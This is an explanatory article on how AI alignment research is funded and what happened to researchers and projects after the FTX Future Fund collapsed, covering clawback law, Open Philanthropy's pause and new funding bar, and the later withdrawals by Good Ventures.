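# What happened to AI alignment researchers and their projects when a major funder withdrew

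## How alignment research is paid for and what a withdrawal can do to it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities and advising governments. Alignment researchers work in non-profit institutes, universities and the companies that build the models, and some work alone on short grants. Few of them have anything to sell, so most depend on a small number of backers.

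Two of those backers withdrew suddenly. The Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grantmaking fund, opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on aligning superhuman AI and dissolved it in May 2024. Both left behind people who had planned around the money and projects at various stages.

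### What the money buys

Salaries are the basic expense in alignment research, though not always most of the total. Stephen McAleese, who compiled the main funders' grant records for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), estimated that a researcher costs an employer about twice their gross salary once taxes, insurance, offices, travel and computing are included. He based this on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked mostly on theory, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. The experiments probably explain much of the difference.

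McAleese's estimates of median pay at companies ranged from $150,000 a year at Conjecture, a London start-up, to $360,000 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Senior staff at non-profits can earn salaries within this range. In May 2026 the job board Jobera listed a senior research scientist position at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, at $200,000 to $250,000.

The other large cost is computing power, or compute, which means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. MATS, a twelve-week programme that pairs would-be researchers with experienced mentors, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, plus housing, meals and travel. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on its technical tracks, a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times the stipend.

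Universities typically pay professors' salaries, while grants pay for doctoral students, junior researchers and compute. In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy made one of the largest such grants, $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A researcher's university affiliation is therefore weak evidence that the university or a government funds the work. McAleese believed that Open Philanthropy and similar funders paid for most of the academic safety groups he knew of. He estimated that academia contributed only about $1 million a year beyond that, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million.

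### The backers in 2022

Four charitable funds and a handful of companies paid for most alignment research in 2022. The estimates below are McAleese's. His company figure is an annual rate he calculated in 2023, and his median grant sizes are based on all the years for which he had records.

| Backer | AI safety spending, 2022 | Median grant | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million | $265,000 | mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
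| Future Fund | about $32 million, February to August | no estimate | FTX |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $7 million | $216,000 | mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5 million | $23,000 | about 40% Open Philanthropy, about 50% direct donations |
| Laboratories at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture | about $32 million a year | none | profits and investors |

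The four charitable rows add up to about $117 million. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) supplied about 62% of that, and the Future Fund supplied 27% in roughly half a year.

The four funds were also less independent of one another than their separate names suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund, the one most willing to support individuals, drew two-fifths of its income from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took advice from several people, but most of the money it spent was Tallinn's. Six "recommenders" took part in its second round of 2022, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022), and all six were advising Tallinn. All four funds also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, so a shock to that movement's donors or reputation could affect several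 of them at once.

McAleese counted only work aimed at risks from advanced AI, which excludes research on fairness, privacy or disinformation. His chart of the main funds omits smaller funds, individual donors, academic grants and company laboratories. He estimated spending by company laboratories separately, and because he had to guess the size of their teams, his estimate ranges from $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was too low, since a company like OpenAI probably spends far more on compute than a non-profit does. By the January 2025 edition of the overview, he had added large cryptocurrency gifts, including $15 million to MIRI, but the chart still left out a $665 million gift made in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

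Two further gaps matter more for anyone studying a withdrawal. Funders often record a multi-year grant entirely in the year they award it, so an apparent collapse in spending may only reflect a year of few new awards after a year of many. The Future Fund's $32 million is a total of awards, and McAleese warned that it could be too high if recipients never received many of them.

### A grant from outside and a job inside

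A researcher or organisation applies for an outside grant, and the funder promises a sum, which it pays at once or in instalments. A *committed grant* is money a funder has promised but not necessarily paid. Before the money arrives, the recipient may have hired an assistant, signed a lease or turned down a job. If the funder then fails, the recipient loses the unpaid instalments and any prospect of renewal. The recipient may also have to return money it has already received through a *clawback*, in which the estate of a bankrupt company recovers money the company paid out before it failed.

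The grantee still keeps the code, the data and the collaborators, and a professor keeps the post. Another funder can take over the same project with little more than a bank transfer. The harm depends on how many funders the recipient had. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit, received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022, so it could have lost either and kept going for a while. Someone living on a single grant of $23,000 has no second funder to rely on.

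Alignment researchers at AI companies rely on their employer, rather than on grants, for salaries, chips, unreleased models and engineering tools. If the company dissolves their team, they may well still be paid, because managers can move them to other teams and rival laboratories want to hire them, but they may lose the resources their projects need. A promise of compute, such as the one OpenAI made to the Superalignment team, is an internal budget decision that managers can revise without telling anyone outside the company. Researchers who resign can't take the models, unpublished results or code with them.

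Whether a project can move to another institution depends on the resources it needs. Anthropic's four-month programme for outside fellows provides a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. The fellows mainly use openly released models and public interfaces to commercial ones, and research like this can move to a university or a non-profit. A project that has to train a model as large as a company's best one can't make that move on any stipend listed above.

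A dispersed team may also be harder to replace than a lost grant. McAleese noted that MATS, then called SERI MATS, had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and accepted about 60, although the programme cost less than $1 million. He concluded that good leaders and experienced researchers were scarcer than money or willing newcomers. The inference is loose, since the number of applicants is poor evidence of how many were good. But if he was right, a new donor can replace lost money within weeks, while replacing a scattered group of mentors takes longer.

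In practice, dependence on foundations and dependence on companies overlap. Open Philanthropy paid the company Conjecture $457,000 to run the MATS programme in London. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants to outside researchers, and the recipients then depended on a company much as others depended on a foundation.

### Stranded researchers, orphaned agendas and bandwagons

A *stranded researcher* is someone who committed time or a career step to work whose backer then withdrew, such as a student who deferred a doctorate for a year of independent research and lost the stipend in the second month. An *orphaned agenda* is a research direction that has lost the funder or team that sustained it. Either can happen without the other. Everyone on a dissolved team may find a better-paid job within a month while nobody continues the team's experiments, and a student may lose a stipend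 for work in a direction that dozens of others still pursue.

A *bandwagon* is a rapid gathering of researchers around one direction, in this case after a funder backs it. A single call for proposals can start one. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a count of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, found that 68% of the $28 million awarded in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do, and that most of those grants came from one call. Grants for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The count relies mostly on grant titles, and large multi-year grants could account for part of the 2022 peak. Even so, a direction can lose a funder that is still making grants. Bandwagons also make it harder to set a baseline for judging the effects of a withdrawal, because a direction at its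 peak has more papers than it would have had without the funder's encouragement, and some of the later decline is only researchers moving on to other work.

### How to tell what happened

After a withdrawal, work can *stall* (new work declines), *migrate* (the same people or methods continue under another funder) or *persist* (work continues without replacement support). Anyone can use public sources to check which of these happened. Papers usually name their funders and their authors' employers, several funders publish their grants, and researchers tend to keep their web pages current.

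| Outcome | Who pays for the work now | Where the authors work | New papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | nobody | anywhere, on other subjects | only those already under way when the backer left |
| Migrate | a new backer that one can name | a new employer, or the old one with new money | continue, with thanks to the new backer |
| Persist | no new backer; savings, spare time or an ordinary university salary | mostly where they were | continue, often more slowly |

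The third column of the table can mislead if read alone. A researcher may leave a dissolved team for a rival laboratory and take up a different problem, leaving nobody working on the old one. People and agendas therefore need to be assessed separately. For a person, the criteria are whether they still do alignment research and who pays them. For an agenda, the criterion is whether new papers use its methods, whoever writes them.

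Any judgement made within a year of a withdrawal is provisional, because a paper published six months afterwards usually reports experiments done before the withdrawal, and an organisation with a year's reserves will seem to be surviving until they run out. Company research is also hard to track because laboratories don't publish everything, and a team may go quiet because its employer has become more secretive, even though the work continues.

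### The counterfactual problem

A withdrawal may have done harm even if all these checks come out well and the direction has more papers three years after its backer left than before. An invented example shows how.

Suppose researchers publish 100 alignment papers in year one, 20 of them on direction A, and then A's funder withdraws. By year four, the field publishes 400 papers a year, 40 of them on A. Output on A has doubled, but its share of the field has fallen from 20% to 10%. If A had grown as fast as the field, it would have produced 80 papers. Measured by share, the withdrawal reduced A's output by 40 papers a year, although the count alone shows no loss.

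What matters is how many papers A would have produced had the backer stayed, which nobody can observe, so neither figure is the right one. The best available substitute is a similar direction whose backer did stay. If direction B also began with 20 papers and reached 60, then by that comparison A lost about 20 papers a year.

Now suppose that 10 of B's 60 papers came from researchers who left A when the money stopped. Without the withdrawal, B would have had 50 papers, and so would A if it had grown like B. So A lost 10 papers, half of what the simple comparison gave, and the two directions together lost none, since 40 and 60 add up to the same total as 50 and 50. The withdrawal only changed what people worked on. Whether that is harmful depends on whether A was the more useful direction, and we can't tell that from the number of papers.

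Rescue money can hide a loss in the opposite way. If another funder with a fixed budget saves direction A, it has to turn down some other proposal. Direction A then passes the test for migration, but the rejected proposal never becomes a project, so no later survey will find it.

AI safety has grown very quickly, which makes the effects of a funder's withdrawal harder to judge. McAleese cited an estimate of about $9 million in total spending for 2017. Four funds alone provided $117 million in 2022, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026. With that much money arriving, a research direction that kept even a few adherents would probably have more papers now than in 2022, whatever its funder did. Conversely, an agenda can stall after a withdrawal because researchers had already answered its question or found a better method. In that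 case, it would have stalled even if the funder had kept paying.

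## The FTX Future Fund: what was promised, paid and lost

The Future Fund began operating in late February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, provided most of its money. Its grant figures covered eleven categories, including AI, pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to a Reuters report, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023).

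To spend at that rate, the fund had to find recipients quickly, so it tried several methods. Its staff chose 25 grants, worth about $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which the fund accepted 69, worth about $26 million. It also gave more than 100 *regrantors* budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, from which they could recommend grants. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually replied within 72 hours. These figures come from the FTX Future Fund's first public update, in June 2022, which also describes how the fund approved a grant to a law student within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose biosecurity work over a law firm's offer. Someone who gets an answer that fast may well turn down the alternative before any money arrives.

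By 1 September the fund's website showed $160 million in grants and investments, according to The Logic's *FTX's charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars*. In early November, CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading company, relied heavily on FTT, a token issued by FTX. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), though Howcroft dates their public statement to the 11th. In that statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but did not say how many. On 11 November Alameda filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, in a filing that covered 134 companies.

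### People and dollars

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classed 76 of them, worth about $20 million, as AI. (McAleese's higher figure of $32 million covers grants up to August.) Regrantors made 60 of the 76, worth about $11 million, and 15 came from the open call, worth about $5 million. The other was a staff grant of about $4 million.

One of the largest regrants was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. If the fund counted that as AI, as seems likely, the other 59 AI regrants averaged only about $100,000. The fund did not publish AI grants by size, but it did so for all its areas together:

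| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | about $2 million | 45% | 2% |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | about $20 million | 39% | 15% |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | about $109 million | 16% | 83% |

The 119 smallest grants averaged about $17,000, and regrantors made 110 of them. They included more than 20 awards of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety.

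If every grant on the June list had gone unpaid, another donor could have replaced all those under $50,000 for about $2 million, less than half of Ought's grant. That would have restored 45% of the awards. Replacing the other 55% would have cost $130 million. The small grants were a tiny share of the money, but many of them must have been one person's income for a summer or a year.

The small grants totaled only $2 million, but they would have been hard to rescue. A donor would have had to make 119 separate decisions to spend that money, nearly as many as for the other $130 million, and would first have had to find the people. The FTX Future Fund reported that it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors brought in. The regrantors still knew those people after the collapse, but they no longer had budgets. Emergency money from other funders therefore had to reach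 many people who had never dealt with those funders.

The June figures don't measure the loss. A student with a stipend for the summer of 2022 had probably received and spent it by November. The awards most likely to be unpaid were the later ones, and the fund published less about those.

### Who had the money in November

"Promised" covers several different things here. The fund set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, who had used about $31 million by mid-June. The rest was only a budget. Possible applicants lost their chance at it, but nobody had a claim to it. The $160 million on the website in September, like McAleese's figure, appears to count awards rather than payments. Only people with an award could lose a committed grant, and what they lost depended on how much had arrived:

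| Position on 11 November 2022 | Immediate loss | Standing in the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Never paid | the whole grant | possibly a creditor for the whole grant |
| Part paid | the remaining instalments | possibly a creditor for the rest, and at risk of clawback on the money already received |
| Fully paid | none | at risk of clawback on the whole grant |

Howcroft reported that the fund awarded Korbinian Kettnaker $158,000 for a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge but never paid him. He needed about £45,000 a year, including £27,000 in fees, so the grant would have covered nearly three of the four years. He began in October 2022, and although the money had not arrived by November, he expected it before his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest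 of the academic year, and left on 1 February, less than twelve weeks after the fund's team resigned. His subject was at most adjacent to alignment research, but alignment students with unpaid grants faced the same kind of deadline.

Another grantee, in the United States, had received more than $150,000 and by April 2023 was trying to return it before being ordered to. Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many intended to wait. Howcroft gives no example of a grantee who had received only part of a grant. Those grantees were in the most awkward position, since they could owe the estate money while it also owed them money.

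The anonymous American grantee believed, judging by the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. By the fund's own figures, it made only 119 grants under $50,000 to anyone in the first half of 2022. The grantee could still be right if the fund made many more small grants after June, or if students got FTX money through other organisations.

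Publicly named grantees are a poor sample of the whole. Among the grants it found interesting or representative, the FTX Future Fund listed $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary and compute for alignment research. Both awards date from before mid-June, so both researchers may have received all their money long before the collapse. Tracing named grantees will overestimate how many continued their research, because people with visible careers are easier to find than people who gave up research in 2023. News reports probably have the opposite bias, since reporters are more likely to write about a student who has to leave Cambridge than one whose grant arrived on time.

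### How a clawback works

A bankrupt company's new managers and their lawyers collect its assets and divide them among the creditors. They can add to those assets through clawbacks, which recover money the company paid out before it went bankrupt. Clawbacks are meant to treat creditors alike, and recipients may have to return money even if they did nothing wrong.

The estate first has to show that the money belonged to one of the bankrupt companies, which was less obvious for a charity's grants than for a payment to a supplier. Robert Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the FTX investigations, reported in *FTX Examiner's Initial Report* (2024) that the FTX Foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own. The estate's lawyers negotiated at length with recipients, partly to establish that the money had come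 from FTX.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), the estate can bring a *preference* claim for payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the creditor was an insider. The estate has to show that the company was insolvent, that it paid a creditor for a debt it already owed, and that the payment left the creditor better off than a liquidation would have. The rule stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full while the others get a fraction.

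This rule is hard to apply to grants. If FTX had a binding agreement with a researcher, each instalment paid off an existing debt and could count as a preference. If the fund sent a gift without such an agreement, there was no earlier debt. A binding agreement therefore lets an unpaid grantee claim as a creditor, but may weaken the position of one who was paid.

The law firm Barnes Walker's glossary entry *Section 547* lists several defences to a preference claim, including that the recipient gave the company new value at the time of the payment or afterwards, and that the payment was made in the ordinary course of business. Neither defence obviously suits a researcher, whose work may benefit the world without bringing FTX any money. Commenters disagreed on this point under *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), in which Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained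 the rules. One suggested that a grant improved FTX's reputation, which might count as value. Another doubted that a court would accept charitable work as a substitute for money.

The estate can reach further back with a *fraudulent transfer* claim, which covers payments made in the two years before the filing. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before FTX failed, so this covered every grant it paid. Under Section 548 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code, the estate can win such a claim in two ways. It can prove that the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Or it can show that the company got less than reasonably equivalent value in return and was insolvent or in one of several similar conditions, such as having too little capital for its business. The second way requires no proof of bad intent, and a gift is close to the clearest example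 of a company getting too little in return.

A recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it only to the extent that they gave the company value for it, so an innocent grantee could still have to return it. An exception for charitable donations would have helped hardly anyone here, because it covers only gifts from natural persons to qualified charities. Most of FTX's money came from companies, and grantees such as students aren't qualified charities. The exception also doesn't apply where the estate can prove intent to defraud.

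In a hypothetical example of how the dates work, a grantee signs a binding agreement with the fund on 1 June 2022 for $90,000, payable in three equal instalments.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | $30,000 arrives, 133 days before the filing | too early for a preference claim, but open to a fraudulent transfer claim |
| 13 August 2022 | the 90-day window opens | |
| 1 September 2022 | $30,000 arrives, 71 days before the filing | open to both claims |
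| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | |
| 1 December 2022 | the last $30,000 does not arrive | she may claim it as an unsecured creditor |
| 11 November 2024 | the ordinary deadline for the estate to sue passes | |

By December 2022 she has received $60,000 and probably spent some of it on rent, but the estate might try to reclaim all of it. She may also be owed $30,000, but in November 2022 Open Philanthropy's counsel could not tell whether anything would be left for unsecured creditors, especially those who weren't customers of the exchange. (Counsel put the start of the 90-day window at "approximately" 11 August, but counting back from the filing gives 13 August.) The last date in the table is based on the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustee's Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, according to which the estate has two years from a voluntary filing to sue to recover payments,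 with some extra time if the court appoints a trustee late in that period.

### What the estate collected

Some recipients of Future Fund grants returned all the money, while others settled, waited or never heard from the FTX estate. BERI, a non-profit that supports university research groups, paid back all its FTX money, and in February 2023 the University of Toronto was preparing to repay a grant of $492,119 (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). McAleese's funding overview states that the Future Fund's later grants had to be returned, which is too strong as a general statement because repayment was a legal risk and did not happen in every case.

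In December 2022 the estate gave an email address for recipients who wanted to return money. On 5 February 2023 it asked recipients of FTX contributions to repay by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who refused. The February announcement did not mention the Future Fund by name. According to Cleary's *FTX Examiner's Initial Report*, the estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations by the whole FTX group, to causes of every kind, and pursued the largest first. They contacted more than 300 non-profits that had received over $200 million between them. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million, roughly a third of the money, from more than 50 of these non-profits without going to court. They concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in.

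That conclusion came too late to spare many small grantees the worry. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by a lawyer at Open Philanthropy, mentions many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and the lawyer did not know where the estate drew the line for "smallest". Recipients may have to hire a lawyer to answer such a letter, even though it isn't a lawsuit. While the threat lasted, a careful grantee would have left the money in the bank, so a project could stop even if its grant had been paid in full. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that stopped for this reason.

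The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have sought an extension, according to a January 2025 post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees were then safe unless the estate had already sued them, they had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline, or, possibly, foreign law allowed a later suit. One commenter in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, thought FTX's lawyers were unlikely to pursue a grant as small as theirs. Another small grantee gave the whole sum to anti-poverty charities after the deadline passed.

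## Who replaced the FTX money

Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy stopped making most new grants in the causes the Future Fund had supported. It had been the obvious candidate to take over the Future Fund's grants, since it supported the same causes and had no money in FTX.

### Why Open Philanthropy paused

By 13 November 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had announced a pause on "longtermist" grants, those aimed at the long-run future. At Open Philanthropy these funded work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky hoped to lift the pause within about a month. Until then, Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments, protect its core grantees from damaging disruption and make some urgent grants, mostly small ones that seemed highly likely to qualify. Its open calls stayed open, but most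 applicants would have to wait.

He gave several reasons. The Future Fund's grantees would now apply to Open Philanthropy, so it would have to turn down a larger share of proposals. The number of people working in these fields was also growing. Open Philanthropy's own assets had also shrunk, in the same year as the fortune behind the Future Fund. Alexander Berger, the other co-chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets lost almost half their value over 2022, the same year Open Philanthropy recommended a record $650 million in grants. Berger later attributed much of the fall to the price of Meta shares.

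The collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explained that where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of total spending. Under that assumption, halving total spending doubles what the next dollar achieves. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to grant tens of billions of dollars, which Berger called very wrong in hindsight. When it dropped that forecast, its estimate of future funding for work on global catastrophes fell by more than half, and its estimate of the value of an extra grant more than doubled.

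Commenters under Karnofsky's post disagreed about what to do with that argument. One suggested asking the former Future Fund staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those, since somebody had already assessed them. Another replied that FTX's support didn't prove a project was good, and preferred three-month exit grants that would give people time to find something else. The Future Fund vetted its grants quickly, which supports the second commenter's view.

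### How it reset the bar

The pause lasted roughly seven weeks. On 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) described how his staff had chosen the new standard, a process he called messy and pragmatic, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant well above the next million. Karnofsky merged their lists, added some grants by FTX-associated funders, and divided the combined list into tiers.

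He then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year to use up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. He compared these rates with the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and settled on funding tier 4 and better, plus tier 5 grants that took little time to investigate and didn't imply a very long commitment.

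About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months, by value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify. He published no such figure for the FTX grants in the ranking, but if they were as good as Open Philanthropy's own, a little over half the money would have qualified.

The standard was stricter than Open Philanthropy's finances required. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate, which implies that it was about 4% of capital a year. At a 5% return, spending at that rate would never use up the money. He held back deliberately because he expected good proposals to multiply faster than the assets over the next few years. He also expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise despite the stricter standard. A researcher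 with an unpaid Future Fund grant therefore had to compete with a growing number of applicants for money that Open Philanthropy was saving for later ones.

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could tell exactly where its funding bar was, because it defined the bar by comparison with particular grants and kept the list private. One commenter who helped start new charities found that this made founders more hesitant. Others thought a public list would mislead people, who would take a grant's tier as a judgement of the whole organisation.

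### The call of 16 November

While the pause was in force, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or community building. The invitation covered people still owed money, people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside to return it, and anyone else affected by the collapse, such as someone expecting a regrant from an organisation that FTX had promised to fund. A staff member confirmed that grantees with plenty of savings could also apply.

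Open Philanthropy judged these proposals by the same standard as its other longtermist applications, except that it gave some weight to the benefits of stability and continuity. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. The form was short. One applicant reported that people were asked for their old Future Fund application and told to write nothing new. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent, but allowed itself longer for borderline cases.

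A commenter proposed that Open Philanthropy guarantee grantees against clawback, which might have cost little and spared many people stress and excessive caution. A staff member answered that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer this, "for various reasons". Another commenter supplied a plausible one. A public guarantee could have encouraged the estate to sue grantees and given it less reason to settle cheaply, just as someone with a broken leg has more reason to sue a student with insurance than one with no money. Open Philanthropy did encourage worried grantees to apply for replacement funding, including organisations that didn't want to pay staff with money they might have to return.

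Few results have been published. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career transitions by individual Future Fund grantees, a figure it updated in March 2024. The programme's total is higher, because grants to organisations and some other grants are listed on separate pages. The $753,162 would have supported about 44 people at $17,000 each, the average of the Future Fund's grants under $50,000, or 15 people at $50,000 each. A career transition grant may also pay for someone to leave a project, so the figure doesn't show how much research continued. Berger reported that the call had turned up strong opportunities across the catastrophic risk programmes and that Open Philanthropy had helped "some of those organizations", but he gave no number for either.

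### The smaller funds

Others moved faster. *FTX-collapse-related resources*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates Nonlinear's offer of emergency funding to 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy filing, and a round of AI safety microgrants to 14 November. A job-matching service for grantees followed on 21 November, the same day Open Philanthropy said it would hold an essay contest to replace one the Future Fund had sponsored.

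Jaan Tallinn provided larger help, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave roughly $18 million to all its causes in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023 alone. He was also the main source of the $5 million behind Lightspeed Grants, a quick-turnaround programme that opened in 2023 and drew about 600 applications. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit, ran the programme. It also operates LessWrong, the forum on which many alignment researchers publish.

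Five grantmaking bodies, including Lightspeed Grants, opened in 2023. Four of them committed a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, some of it from donors who already gave to similar work. Even if all of that money had been new and had gone to AI safety, it would have been less than a third of the $32 million that the Future Fund awarded to AI safety in about half a year. In mid-2023 McAleese projected that the main funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022, although he probably underestimated Open Philanthropy's grants.

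The shortage affected the Long-Term Future Fund most directly. In September 2023 the fund reported that it could use about $450,000 more a month for the next six months, enough for nearly 20 grants a month at its median of $23,000. The six-month gap of $2.7 million was larger than the total the Future Fund had awarded in grants under $50,000 by mid-June 2022. Part of the gap arose because Open Philanthropy stopped paying the fund directly, to make the two organisations more independent, and instead offered to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, until early 2024. Shorter grants would have made the money last longer, but one grantmaker warned that moving independent researchers from twelve-month to three-month grants would push some into academia or companies and leave others job-hunting for much of the grant.

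By then Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff than by money. In September 2023 it had one grantmaker who worked primarily on technical AI safety. Berger later wrote that its grants on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff making them had only doubled, and that in 2023 the programme had expanded mainly by hiring. Open Philanthropy's assets had also recovered about half their losses by March 2024. So for much of 2023 it had too few people to assess small applications, and the fund best placed to assess them was short of money.

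### Good Ventures leaves some areas

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 14 June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not leave any whole programme, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in most areas. It said it was making the cuts because its leaders had too little time and energy for so many strategies. It added that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

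Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023, and five per cent of that would be about $38 million. That is close to the Future Fund's AI total, although this money was spread across every cause Good Ventures supports.

Good Ventures did not list the areas it would stay out of, but Berger named one in a forum post on the decision, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. A commenter added wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Open Philanthropy identified more of these areas on 1 October 2025, when it wrote that Good Ventures was again open to digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some smaller areas such as "macrostrategy", the study of humanity's long-run prospects.

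The exclusion that most affected alignment research was "rationality community building", meaning support for the network of people around LessWrong. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's account that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures money for an organisation that did almost any of this work, however strong the case for its other projects. Lightcone attributed the rule to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. In the discussion under Berger's post, Moskovitz called this explanation too narrow. He said that defending a grant also takes energy and political influence and causes him stress, and that he had pulled back where he had little conviction and saw a high potential for trouble. He accepted that his decisions had made others more cautious, but said he hadn't intended this.

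Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, believed the loss was well over 5%, because the excluded areas had drawn donors such as Tallinn into the field. He wrote that he had built Lightspeed Grants so that funders besides Tallinn could use it, and that he largely stopped work on it because Open Philanthropy ended its support for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have diversified anything by funding the programme, since Tallinn was already the donor. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that the aim was to attract new donors later. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged this work and accepted much of the responsibility for lost time.

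### What notice was worth to Lightcone

Lightcone lost funding from both the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* records that it had relied mostly on Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a large contribution from the Future Fund in 2022. The Future Fund's support stopped without warning, while Open Philanthropy's ended in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) recommended $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. On the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka dated the tighter restrictions to mid-2023 or early 2024, though the hosts called the episode one-sided. By June 2024 Good Ventures had told the grantees it was leaving immediately, but it didn't publish how much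 time each had.

Lightcone Infrastructure therefore had at least some months, and for part of its work more than a year, to find other money, but it still nearly ran out. In late 2024 it asked the public for $3 million for the next twelve months and reported about $200,000 in the bank, enough for less than four weeks at that rate. It wrote that most of its previous funders could no longer support it or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with its value for money.

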